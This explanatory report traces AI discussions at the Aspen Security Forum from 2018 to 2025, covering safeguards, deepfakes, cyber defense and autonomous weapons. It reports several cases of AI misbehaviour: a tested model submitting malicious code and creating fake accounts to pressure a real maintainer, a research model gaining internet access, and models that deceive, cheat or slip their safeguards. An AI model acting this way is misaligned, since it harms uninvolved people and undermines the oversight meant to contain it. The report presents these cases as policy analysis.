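# AI at the Aspen Security Forum, 2018–2025

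## The Forum and its AI panels before ChatGPT

The Aspen Security Forum is an annual conference on national security and foreign policy in Aspen, Colorado. Ministers, generals, intelligence chiefs, company executives and academics take questions on stage, usually from a journalist. It began in 2010, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Tune in for Special Broadcasts from the 2026 Aspen Security Forum* (2026). David Sanger of The New York Times, who has attended from the start, recalled while moderating the Forum's 2025 *Cyber Intelligence* panel that the early years focused on counterterrorism and the next ones on cyber threats. Artificial intelligence came later. In 2018 it shared a panel with drones and quantum computing, and by 2025 it had its own sessions, with staff from Anthropic and OpenAI on stage. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

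The Forum is the public gathering of the Aspen Strategy Group, a program of the nonprofit Aspen Institute. The group traces its origins to 1971, when the strategist Paul Doty began a yearly meeting on arms control. William Perry, Brent Scowcroft and Joseph Nye formally founded it in 1984. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, now chair the group, and Anja Manuel directs both it and the Forum. The group's other meetings remain off the record, including any discussion of AI.

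Philanthropies, corporations and individuals fund the Aspen Strategy Group, which runs the forum. The Aspen Institute's undated *Aspen Strategy Group Supporters* lists Lockheed Martin, Bank of America and the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, among others. Executives from these supporters sometimes appear on stage. In 2020 Bridgewater's chief executive, David McCormick, interviewed Defense Secretary Mark Esper, and in 2025 the president of Lockheed Martin Space joined the panel on space. These appearances are weak evidence of influence, since Lockheed, for example, would belong on a space panel anyway.

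Most editions run for about four days in July. Because of the pandemic, the 2020 and 2021 editions were held online in August. The 2020 Forum ran August 4–6 and was free to watch, as the Aspen Institute announced in *Aspen Security Forum Goes Digital in 2020*. The 2021 Forum lasted only two days, August 3 and 4. The July schedule returned in 2022. The group also holds a smaller winter edition in Washington.

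A typical session lasts 30 to 50 minutes, including a few audience questions. In *Addressing Today's Threat & Ensuring Tomorrow's Edge*, a 2023 panel on defense technology, three speakers shared 35 minutes. The moderator, Gordon Lubold of The Wall Street Journal, warned them at the start that he would hold them to "very short answers," then interrupted a senior Pentagon official before she had finished describing her program. In *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), four panelists shared 40 minutes. Speakers can state a position in that time, but they rarely have to defend it against a second or third objection.

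### What the record can show

The organizers choose who speaks, and the companies choose whom to send. For the session on AI and national security in the Aspen Security Forum (2025) program, Anthropic sent its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, and OpenAI sent Katrina Mulligan of its government business. Google's speaker in both 2023 and 2025 was Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. Their job is to deal with governments. Serving officials come to explain and defend current policy. Manuel, who runs the event, has also spoken on AI panels. The agenda is therefore decent evidence of what the organizers thought worth a slot and what institutions wanted to say in public, but much weaker evidence of what their engineers or analysts believed.

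The recordings are a better authority than the transcripts wherever wording matters. The Forum warns on some transcripts that software produced the text and that it may contain errors. Some errors are comic. The 2023 defense transcript gives the name of William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, as "Bill, the plan." Others could mislead, as when the Aspen Security Forum's *From Acquisition to Adoption* (2025) turns Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, into "Andrew," and what must have been a new era of great-power competition into a "New Year."

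On July 14, 2025, the day before that year's Forum opened, the Pentagon withdrew its speakers. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said this was because the Forum's values "do not align with the values of the DoD," in a statement printed in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon pulls speakers from Aspen Security Forum day before event* (2025). The Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, told Just the News, the right-leaning site that broke the story, that the event promoted "the evil of globalism" and hatred of the president, and objected to its invitations to former officials. Axios reported in *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* (2025) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the site's headline with the comment "Correct."

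The organizers replied that they had welcomed senior officials from both parties for more than a decade and had invited senior Trump administration officials that year, including several of cabinet rank, and that "our invitations remain open." The record mostly supports their claim of balance. Axios noted that three people who had served in Trump's first administration, including Esper, were still due to speak, alongside veterans of the Bush, Obama and Biden administrations. Breaking Defense found that Pentagon leaders had been at Aspen as far back as 2010 and during Trump's first term.

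The speakers the Pentagon withdrew in 2025 included the heads of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. They and their colleagues had been due to discuss AI and national security, among other topics, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon yanks speakers from Aspen Security Forum, blasts its values* (2025). At the session on commercial technology, the moderator, Jim Sciutto of CNN, told the audience that the Innovation Unit's speaker was absent because of the decision. He instead asked Joe Felter, a Stanford academic, to judge the unit's performance, and Felter thought it was doing well. No serving official sat on the panel about AI and national security, so the 2025 sessions record what companies and former officials thought of military AI, but almost nothing from the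 people then running it.

Speakers on these panels seldom define the terms they use. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code, as ChatGPT does. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Guardrails are technical or legal limits meant to prevent harm or misuse. Military speakers distinguish a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who sets the limits, watches and can step in. At Aspen, adoption nearly always means the use of AI inside the US military, the intelligence agencies and the rest of government. Some speakers use diffusion to mean the spread of a country's AI abroad, while others mean its spread through that country's own economy. Export controls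 are government rules that restrict foreign sales of goods such as advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

### AI as one technology among many, 2018–2021

In the summer of 2018, the Forum included AI in a panel on emerging technologies. Aspen Public Radio billed the session as a visit to a "brave new world" of AI, drones, robots, quantum computing and data analytics, with their "promise and peril" and their implications for security. The panelists were Teresa Carlson, who ran the government business of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm; Stacey Dixon, deputy director of IARPA, the agency that funds speculative research for US intelligence; Samuel Visner of MITRE, a nonprofit that operates research centers for the federal government; and Representative Will Hurd, a member of the House intelligence committee. Cecilia Kang of The New York Times moderated. The radio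 station's notice does not include the panelists' remarks, so it does not show how worried they were.

On July 19, 2019, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Forum about the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), a project to replace an older military intelligence database. Ashley said that with AI and computer vision, the agency could have "a much richer information environment," according to Van Dam's *Tenth annual Aspen Security Forum* (2019), an account from the agency's own public affairs office. His claim was modest, that software would help analysts organize what they already collected. The exchange was brief and came between discussions of Iran and great-power competition.

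Two other sessions in 2019 came close to the subject. In one, the technology journalist Kara Swisher questioned the director of the Defense Innovation Unit and executives from Oracle and McKinsey. The other, *The Battle with China for Military Technological Dominance*, featured Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, and Tony Thomas, a former commander of US special operations forces. The Forum's page for that session has no transcript.

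Brose returned for the online edition of 2020, this time alone with David Ignatius of The Washington Post, in the Aspen Security Forum's *The Kill Chain* (2020). The session shared its title with a book Brose had just published. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. This session has no transcript either, but his argument that year is clear in a talk he gave at MIT eight weeks later, *Technological Disruption and the Future of War* (Brose, 2020). He held that AI and autonomous systems would define the future, while the traditional sources of American military power eroded and China's forces grew.

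No session in the full list for the Aspen Security Forum (2020) had AI in its title. Apart from Brose's, the session closest to the subject was *On the Front Lines of Defense Innovation in the Digital World* (2020), where Ryan Tseng, chief executive of the drone software company Shield AI, appeared with the head of the Defense Innovation Unit and Kathleen Hicks, who became deputy secretary of defense the next year. For this session too, the Forum published the speakers' names but no transcript.

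The agenda of the Aspen Security Forum (2021) had no AI session, though it had two on cryptocurrency and one on space. Anne Neuberger, the White House deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technologies, had a 45-minute session with Sanger. AI may well have come up, but the agenda doesn't mention it. The omission is a little surprising, because the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had delivered its final report only five months earlier. Congress had created the commission, and its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

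### Schmidt's nuclear comparison, July 2022

Schmidt came to Aspen the next summer, four months before ChatGPT's release. On July 22, 2022, he joined Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Senator Mark Warner, chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, on a panel moderated by Manuel. The panel, the Aspen Security Forum's *A New Frontier* (2022), was subtitled as a discussion of national security, AI and misinformation. The Forum's page has no transcript, but several outlets quoted the discussion at length.

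Asked about morality in technology, Schmidt admitted he had been "very naive" about the power of information in Google's early days, as Fox News quoted him in *US must seek international cyberspace norms*. He thought AI was where the rest of tech had been twenty years earlier, and he wanted people to think these questions through early this time.

Schmidt worried that the American and Chinese governments would misread each other. He argued that Americans see China as corrupt or communist and the Chinese see America as failing, so each side will take the other's work on AI as a sign that it is "up to something." When one side takes precautions, the other cannot tell them from preparations for an attack and responds in kind. Vice's *Eric Schmidt Thinks AI Is as Powerful as Nukes* quotes him as saying that "because you're arming or getting ready, you then trigger the other side." Scholars of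 international relations call this a security dilemma, and it can arise between two nervous parties with poor information even if neither is an aggressor.

Schmidt's proposed remedy came from the Cold War. He said nuclear powers had worked out a "no surprises" rule for tests in the 1950s and 1960s, and eventually a ban. AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach* quotes his example of missile tests, in which whoever launches a missile notifies everyone else, and the others use the launch to train their own defenses. Such a rule requires very little trust, because a rival who knows a launch is coming does not have to guess what it means. Schmidt wanted something similar for "AI surprises," but saw nobody who could arrange it. He did not know who in the US government would take the job, and he considered the situation worse in China, where he said, "I've tried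 to find that person and I can't find them." He said nobody was working on the problem, "and yet AI is that powerful."

Nuclear arms control took longer, and involved more scares, than Schmidt suggested. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 with almost no warning. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and Washington and Moscow did not agree to give notice of certain missile launches until 1971. Even so, the precedent shows what rivals can eventually agree on.

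Vice objected that the nuclear treaties followed decades of test explosions and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI "hasn't proved itself anywhere near as destructive." It thought AI was mostly less clever than people believed. AI could make striking pictures and win at the video game StarCraft II, but it still struggled to drive through a big city. Vice saw the real danger in systems that absorb the prejudices of the people who build them.

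Part of that objection is out of date because AI's abilities grew quickly after 2022, but the central comparison still holds, since no AI system has done anything resembling Hiroshima. That may not defeat Schmidt's proposal. Vice read it as a call for mutual assured destruction, the threat that any nuclear attack will bring a ruinous reply. The phrase "deterrence treaty" does appear in the coverage, but the mechanism Schmidt described was advance notice, which makes sense for any technology that two armed rivals might misread, even one far less destructive than a bomb. The proposal's urgency does depend on the nuclear comparison. If AI is an ordinary technology, governments can wait for the first bad scare and negotiate afterwards, as they did before.

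The other two panelists talked more about cyberattacks than about AI, but some of what they said bears on Schmidt's idea. Warner recalled that the United States had walked away from efforts to set international cyber rules in the 1990s, and he had some sympathy for officials who fear that America would keep such rules while its enemies broke them. He still wanted a debate about particular cases, such as whether a government should need less proof of who was responsible before it retaliates for an attack that brings down a health care system. Smith responded to the fear of cheating by saying "there's never been a rule that wasn't violated by somebody," which is why societies have police and courts. Those work well inside a country, but there is no court that both the United States and China would obey, and neither man explained what would take its place. Warner also complained that America's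 share of chip manufacturing had dropped from about 33 percent to 10 or 11 percent while China spent more than $150 billion on subsidies.

Schmidt had already raised this concern at Stanford in October 2019, when he talked about deterrence between states in the age of AI and regretted the lack of a "common regime" for handling more general systems, as VentureBeat reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns against overregulation of AI* (2019). A 2025 paper he wrote with Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI went further. According to Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)*, it warned against a crash program to build superhuman AI and proposed preparing cyberattacks to disable threatening projects.

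The Forum heard grave warnings about AI before ChatGPT was released. On a 2022 panel, a year before the Forum's 2023 panels on AI risk, a former head of Google compared AI to nuclear weapons. He feared what governments might do to each other out of suspicion. In the published accounts of the panel, nobody raised the possibility that AI systems might escape their makers' control.

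## The case for safeguards first

By July 2023, almost eight months after ChatGPT's public release, the Forum had sessions devoted to AI. On July 19, Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the Biden administration's view on the panel *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*. She wanted the country to seize AI's benefits, but said "we have to start by managing its risks."

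Prabhakar sorted those risks into four classes: the damage false information does to truth, trust and democracy; risks to safety and security, from self-driving cars to cyberattacks and biosecurity; threats to privacy and civil rights, including biased algorithms; and the threat to jobs.

Prabhakar said an AI system should be safe and effective before its release, whether its maker lets anyone download the model or keeps it behind an interface. A company can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have already copied. Prabhakar had worked both in venture capital and at the Defense Department. She said an investor would call this spread democratization while the Pentagon would call it proliferation, and she thought both were right.

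Prabhakar then admitted that "we actually don't have tools and methods today" to know whether a model is safe and effective. The moderator, Ryan Heath of Axios, asked whether that meant the models were unsafe by definition. She answered that nobody knew, and that this was "a bad place to be." The next day, Axios ran the headline *White House can't say what AI is safe* (2023).

Her admission is both the best argument for putting safeguards first and the hardest problem for that position. If nobody can measure safety, releasing a model amounts to testing it on the public. But a government that insisted on proof of safety would have to stop releases indefinitely, and nobody on the panel proposed that. Prabhakar pointed to existing law, which still prohibits fraud when it is committed with a cloned voice. Four federal agencies had recently reminded companies that they would apply existing rules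 to new tools. She said it was not yet clear what regulating the core technology would mean. Manuel thought the government might manage to regulate models that cost $100 million or more to train, because large, known companies make them, but she was close to despair about regulating the many smaller ones.

Kent Walker of Google proposed governing AI in layers. Companies would build in security from the start. Industry groups, which could move faster than legislators, would set standards, much as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical goods. Governments would then write some of those standards into law, and international bodies such as the G7 and the OECD would handle risks that cross borders. Walker wanted rules for particular uses of AI, because regulators already had decades of experience with medicine, finance and transport.

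He said the race should be for the best AI regulations, not the first, and that spending six months or a year working them out would be "a pretty good downpayment on the future." Google had an obvious interest in that timetable, though a rushed law could easily have focused on the wrong danger. But Congress passed no general AI law that year or in the next two.

### Smith's safety brakes

Brad Smith of Microsoft made a more concrete proposal the next day, in the Aspen Security Forum's *Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He called for "safety brakes" around AI models and in the data centers that run them, certainly wherever AI controls electricity, water or traffic. In dozens of films, he said, a human builds a machine that turns against its maker, and the human survives by unplugging it. Smith took that worry seriously and wanted a way to shut AI down designed in advance.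 He said engineers had taken the same approach with circuit breakers and with emergency brakes on buses and elevators.

An elevator brake works because engineers know what a fall looks like and a simple device can detect one. A brake on an AI system needs a way to recognize a dangerous action in time to stop it, which is close to the tool Prabhakar had just said was missing.

Smith also wanted humans in the loop or on the loop in war, so that people would not wake up to find that machines had started one. He allowed an exception for defense. In Ukraine the year before, an AI system had spotted a cyberattack on a shipping company and responded before any person saw it. The exception is hard to limit because governments disagree about what counts as defense. Blocking hostile traffic surely counts, but a government might also claim that disabling the server that sent it is defense. Smith proposed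 establishing norms and backing them with deterrence.

Rob Joyce, the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, was less worried. He expected a "huge advantage to the defense" at least in the near term, because defenders had more resources than criminals and AI was good at detecting AI-generated material. He said his agency had used AI for years but never let it issue a report or make a decision alone. Smith's kind of brake was still only a proposal three years later, when Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, asked for safeguards to protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI.

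### Lawsuits and ignorant regulators

Heidi Heitkamp, a former Democratic senator from North Dakota who spoke on a panel in 2023, thought the media had frightened the public about AI for no good reason. She said people heard "AI" and pictured the Terminator, although they had already been using a form of it when they spoke to Alexa. She granted that there were new threats, but she expected innovation to create jobs, as it had before, and wanted to "ratchet down the rhetoric about being afraid."

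Heitkamp still wanted AI companies held in check, and she expected the courts to do it. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects internet platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. She thought it would not protect generative AI, because the company's own system creates the product. In her view, Google would fix a dangerous product to save its reputation, but a startup might not care, so she wanted the startup's investors to face a financial risk. She said regulation could also help companies in court by giving them an accepted standard to point to.

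Lawsuits have had some effect. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. But a lawsuit normally follows the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Heitkamp's remedy works much better for copyright and defective products than for the biosecurity risks on Prabhakar's list.

Heitkamp's argument about politics was stronger. Prabhakar wanted Congress to pass privacy law and protections for children immediately, because the harms they would address were already happening. Heitkamp replied that voters in a Pennsylvania swing district would bring up guns, schools and student loans, and that most people had stopped caring about their privacy years ago. She said politicians did pay attention when a senator's staff made a deepfake of him saying something he would never say.

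Condoleezza Rice doubted that regulators understood AI. "Regulators will regulate, even if they don't understand what they're regulating," she warned in the Aspen Security Forum's *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024). She thought Congress had an imperfect grasp of where AI was heading and the executive branch had even less. She wanted to educate officials first, partly because she believed that a democracy had to win the race for AI and that hasty rules would slow it down. As an example, she cited William Perry, a founder of the Aspen Strategy Group and one of the cleverest people she knew, who had testified as a Pentagon official in 1978 that he could not see why anybody would want a personal computer.

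The story shows that even clever officials are bad at predicting markets. A safety test requires much less foresight, since an examiner can find out whether a model helps to make a nerve agent without knowing who will buy it. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, made roughly this case on the same panel. She complained that much of the debate was "vibes based," and that people could not yet say what catastrophic risk meant or how to measure it. She therefore welcomed the AI Safety Institute, the US government's new testing body, which could provide a common language and some evidence before anyone wrote rules. That would address much of Rice's objection and begin to provide the tools that Prabhakar lacked.

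### Elections and deepfakes

Most of that 2024 session dealt with a narrower problem, the use of AI to mislead voters. Makanju said OpenAI had taken down several influence operations, and its own tools had cut some investigations from days to minutes. She thought "the bad guys don't really know how to use this stuff yet." The moderator, Alex Ward of Politico, replied, "But they will." Teresa Hutson of Microsoft agreed that foreign governments' efforts had not been very effective so far, and said crowds of users often countered false election stories almost immediately. She worried more about deception in one-to-one contacts, where no other users are present to object.

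Both companies favored labels that show where a picture or recording came from. Makanju described C2PA, a technical standard that attaches what she called a digital passport to a piece of content. News organizations and camera makers were adopting it too, so it could cover more than OpenAI's own images. Hutson gave the example of a Russian video with a BBC logo, which a viewer could check for the BBC's real signature. Such labels help honest publishers prove their work is authentic but do much less against liars, who can leave the label off, and most genuine pictures still have no label either. Makanju said OpenAI also did not let users generate images of real people and was holding back its voice and video software until it trusted the safeguards.

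Rice thought the panel risked overstating the problem. She said that Stalin's agents had targeted disaffected Americans in the 1920s and 1930s without AI, and that foreign trolls succeed today where a society is already divided. She was also glad that Americans were skeptical of what they were told.

The wave of decisive fakes that many people had predicted for 2024 did not come. That December, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated in the year's major elections. The companies' precautions may have helped, but Rice may also be right that old methods of lying were already good enough.

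In the Aspen Security Forum's *From Cybercrime to Deepfakes* (2025), Microsoft's Ginny Badanes recalled that whenever the company tried to talk about AI's benefits that year, people asked whether deepfakes were going to destroy democracy. She said technology companies had made voluntary commitments because legislators could not act before the elections. For the longer term, she used the response to spam as a model. Laws, better filters and public education had together made spam manageable, she said, and no single measure would have been enough.

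Jeh Johnson, a former secretary of homeland security, wanted warnings on AI-made material and a ban on deepfakes in political advertisements. He did not want the government to decide what counted as fake news, because a later government would inherit that power. His proposed ban raises a similar problem. The previous October, a federal judge had blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free speech grounds.

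One exchange in the session shows how far the subject had narrowed. A man in the audience asked whether someone might use AI to hijack nuclear weapons. Johnson declined to guess. Badanes instead brought up the recent use of AI to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio, because there was evidence of that threat. She exaggerated when she said the impostor had been extracting information from world leaders, because US officials had said the attempts failed.

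The narrower focus had advantages, because a deepfake has a victim and often a culprit, and legislators can define the offense. In 2024 Hutson said everyone could agree to regulate fake pornography of teenage girls. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, making it a crime to publish such images, but there was no comparable action on the larger risks.

### Manuel's two disasters

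People at Aspen still discussed those larger risks, but much of the work on them happened in private. In July 2024, more than fifty members and invited experts spent four days on AI and national security, according to the Aspen Strategy Group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2024* (2024). The group called AI the most complex challenge to the world order since nuclear weapons and said that the government "must set forward-looking guardrails."

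The fifteen essays from the workshop, published in the Aspen Strategy Group's *Intelligent Defense* (2024), differ in their priorities. Esper's is about adopting new technology quickly, while Manuel's is titled "It's Time for Limited, Mandatory Testing for AI." The computer scientist Bengio (2024) argued in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that AI would probably match humans across a broad range of mental tasks if current trends continued.

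Manuel raised the subject publicly again on July 18, 2025, in the Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025). She described two possible disasters. In a "9/11 of AI," people use the technology to do physical harm. She said a terrorist trying to build a chemical or biological weapon now has the equivalent of a PhD scientist sitting on his shoulder, though nobody had yet succeeded this way. In a "Chernobyl of AI," the system itself does the harm, perhaps by copying itself or getting around its safeguards.

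A company can defend against a terrorist who wants to use its model by training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious users and preventing theft of the model. These measures don't help much if the model itself is the source of the danger. In that case, the company has to find out what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, and keep it contained in the meantime.

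Manuel thought that neither disaster was inevitable, and she wanted models tested before release to prevent both. She praised Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and for the ability to evade their own safeguards. Companies submitted their models voluntarily. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023, twenty months before she spoke and not three or four years before, as she said, so governments had barely begun this kind of testing.

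The moderator, Mary Louise Kelly of NPR, asked Walker a question about misuse that Google's own AI assistant had written at her request. He said that Google built guardrails into its models, including "deterministic" ones, which apply fixed rules instead of relying on the model's judgment. He said these would matter more as AI agents began to act by themselves. Google's red teams attacked its models to look for ways around the guardrails. Asked whether Google had ever given up something profitable because it was dangerous, he recalled a model that could recognize speech at a distance. Google had published only the part that would help people with hearing loss, because the rest would have been useful for surveillance. He conceded that "nobody is going to be perfect."

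Kelly then raised the paperclip thought experiment, in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes the world to do it. Walker called this the alignment problem, which he defined as making sure that models do what people want, from ordering one pizza instead of ten to not causing grievous harm. He said that Google took the research seriously. He also pointed out that technology had historically made lives mostly longer and better. That record is good evidence about tools, but it includes no technology that could pursue a goal on its own, so it is little help in judging the risk of Manuel's Chernobyl.

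### What became of the safeguards

On July 21, 2023, two days after Prabhakar spoke, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, with some outside help, and protect them from theft. There was no penalty for breaking the promises. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, but not to wait for approval. The US AI Safety Institute followed within days.

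Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Manuel was therefore right to say in July that the administration had not abolished it. The center kept testing models but focused on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. Both institutes now dealt mainly with one of Prabhakar's four classes of risk.

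In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several risks "were only theoretical until this year," citing early signs that models could deceive, cheat and recognize their situation. In June 2026, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models able to overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that companies had a responsibility to safeguard their models (Stassis, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026).

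The Trump administration, which had begun by removing Biden's rules, imposed a much blunter one on June 12, when it placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over security concerns. Lutnick lifted the controls less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Three years of waiting had produced neither the first regulations nor the best ones, which Walker had wanted instead.

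Something like Manuel's second scenario then happened on a small scale. In July 2026, the British institute was testing Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. In replays, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Manuel's comparison to Chernobyl also fits because the reactor there exploded during a safety test. Testing Mythos 5 revealed a dangerous tendency, as she had hoped testing would, but it also gave the model an opportunity to act on it.

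In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said in November that a central system could now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is close to the brake that Smith had described, though OpenAI added it after the incident. Someone must still notice a problem before giving the order, and software can do a lot in the up to 35 seconds it takes to stop.

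People also still make newer versions of the old replies. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, CyberScoop reporter Johnson (2026) found experts who believe that familiar security controls can largely contain hacking by AI agents. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, objects to an "FDA for AI" because drug approval is slow and expensive and still cannot prove that a drug is safe for everyone. This is a fair argument against demanding certainty, but a weaker one against the limited testing Manuel proposed, which could catch some dangerous models without certifying the rest as safe.

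Risk regained a little prominence at the Forum in July 2026, though less than that summer's events might suggest. Only two of the nearly thirty stage sessions in the Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026) had AI in their titles. One was a 45-minute panel on AI, safety and national security, with speakers from Intel, a venture capital firm, a foundation and the Dutch government, but none from a frontier lab. The organizers published one remark from it in the Aspen Security Forum's *2026 ASF* (2026), a complaint by the Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, that "we've been scaring people about AI" and regulating it too soon. By contrast, Manuel warned of "extreme cyberwarfare enabled by AI" in an interview at the event, according to CISAC's *Entering Era with 'Extreme Cyberwarfare Enabled by AI'*. Talal Al Kaissi of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, supported "the right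 safeguards and controls," but as a condition for spreading American AI abroad faster.

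## The case for faster military and intelligence use

Other speakers thought the greater danger was that the United States would use AI too slowly. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency made an early, cautious version of this case at the July 2023 forum. He said AI let his agency's analysts cover more material, faster and more accurately, while people kept the final say.

That arrangement is easy to justify, because a colleague can catch a bad draft before anyone acts on it. Network defense leaves less time for that kind of check, since an attack can be over before anyone reads the alert. Joyce's forecast that AI would favor the defenders was therefore bolder.

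### Joyce's forecast for cyber defense

A year later, in the Aspen Security Forum's *Securing Trust in the Global Digital Economy* (2024), Jeremy Fleming still thought defenders were ahead of attackers. Fleming had run GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He expected to worry more once AI tools could act by themselves, and he doubted that institutions would keep up. Kent Walker of Google hoped AI would reverse the "defender's dilemma," in which the defender must succeed every time and the attacker only once. If AI can find a program's security holes first, the program's owners can patch them before anyone gets in.

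Fleming's worry came true fairly quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about thirty organizations, succeeding in a few cases, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

The first half of Walker's hope came true as well. By mid-November 2026, the year's count of newly recorded software flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credited AI with most of the increase. Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the flaws, the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled.

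Patching has been uneven. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security reported. But in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Joyce's reason for optimism was that defenders have more resources than criminals. That is true of Microsoft, but much less true of volunteers who maintain free programs, or of the small towns that Jon Huntsman, a former governor of Utah, said in 2024 could not afford the expertise.

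### Many machines, few people

Chris Brose of Anduril had been arguing for autonomous weapons since at least 2020. In the Aspen Security Forum's *The Future of Military Power* (2024), he said the US military uses a lot of people to operate a small number of expensive systems. He thought this was a poor way to compete with China, which has four times as many people and increasingly as much money. With autonomy, he argued, the same number of people could supervise far more machines. The moderator, Nick Schifrin of PBS, mentioned General Mark Milley's prediction that robots would make up a third of the US military within 10 to 15 years. Brose thought the military could probably go further.

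Brose based the rest of his argument on Ukraine's losses. Ukraine was losing thousands of drones a month and had used up a decade's worth of Javelin and Stinger missiles in the first months of the war. A new device might work for a few weeks before the enemy adapted to it. Brose therefore wanted weapons that ordinary car workers could assemble and that engineers could keep changing through software. He still wanted more submarines, but said they could not be built in time to help in a war over Taiwan this decade. Anduril sells the kind of weapon he recommended, and three weeks later it announced $1.5 billion in new investment, partly to build a factory.

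Mara Karlin, a former assistant secretary of defense, agreed with the direction but not entirely with the emphasis. She wanted to keep the older systems because the United States has forces around the world and cannot replace them quickly. "This can't just be a story of stuff," she said, since enemies always find a way to counter the dominant weapon, and the side that trains its troops faster gains more. She also warned against learning too much from one war. A German defense official in the audience had just pointed out that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, whereas both sides in a war between the United States and China would.

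Brose did not say how closely people would supervise the drones. One person in charge of a hundred drones cannot study each target, so the more drones each person supervises, the more decisions the machines have to make.

David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, argued at the Aspen Security Forum on July 18, 2025, that the United States should follow Ukraine's move toward unmanned systems. On a recent visit to Ukraine, he had learned from the overall commander that Ukrainian forces had used almost 7,000 drones the day before. Petraeus doubted that the entire US military owned many times that number. He said Ukraine was going to build 3.5 million unmanned systems and had sunk a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with almost no navy of its own. He also mentioned that the American commander in the Pacific hoped to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones and turn it into a "hellscape."

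Petraeus expected the human in the loop to become a human on the loop. Later in the session, he said that AI systems would fight other AI systems and that the human "may or may not even be on the loop all that much," because AI would increasingly write the algorithms too.

His figures are good evidence that future wars will consume enormous numbers of drones, but weaker evidence that the pilots will disappear, since he said most of these drones still had one. Jamming, which he brought up for a different reason, is a better argument for removing the pilot. The Russians jam the radio link between pilot and drone so effectively that Ukrainians now fly thousands of drones on long fiber-optic cables. A drone that finds its own way needs neither radio nor cable. An army might therefore remove the pilot even if the machine's judgment is worse, because a jammed drone would not reach its target.

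### The labs' case for adoption

Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic made the most direct argument for speed in the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025). Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, divided the competition with China into three parts: who has the most advanced models, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and who adopts AI fastest for national security. He said the United States could win the first two and still face a strategic surprise by losing the third.

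In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, many of them better armored, and it lost in six weeks to an army that used its tanks better. That precedent supports using a technology well, though, and a government that buys it in a hurry may use it badly.

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI agreed with Chhabra and was also worried about public opinion. She cited an Edelman survey in which trust in AI was in the 30-percent range in the United States and the 70-percent range in China. She thought Americans might build the best systems and be too scared to use them. The same survey could also support the argument for putting safeguards first, since visible testing is one way to make people less afraid of a technology.

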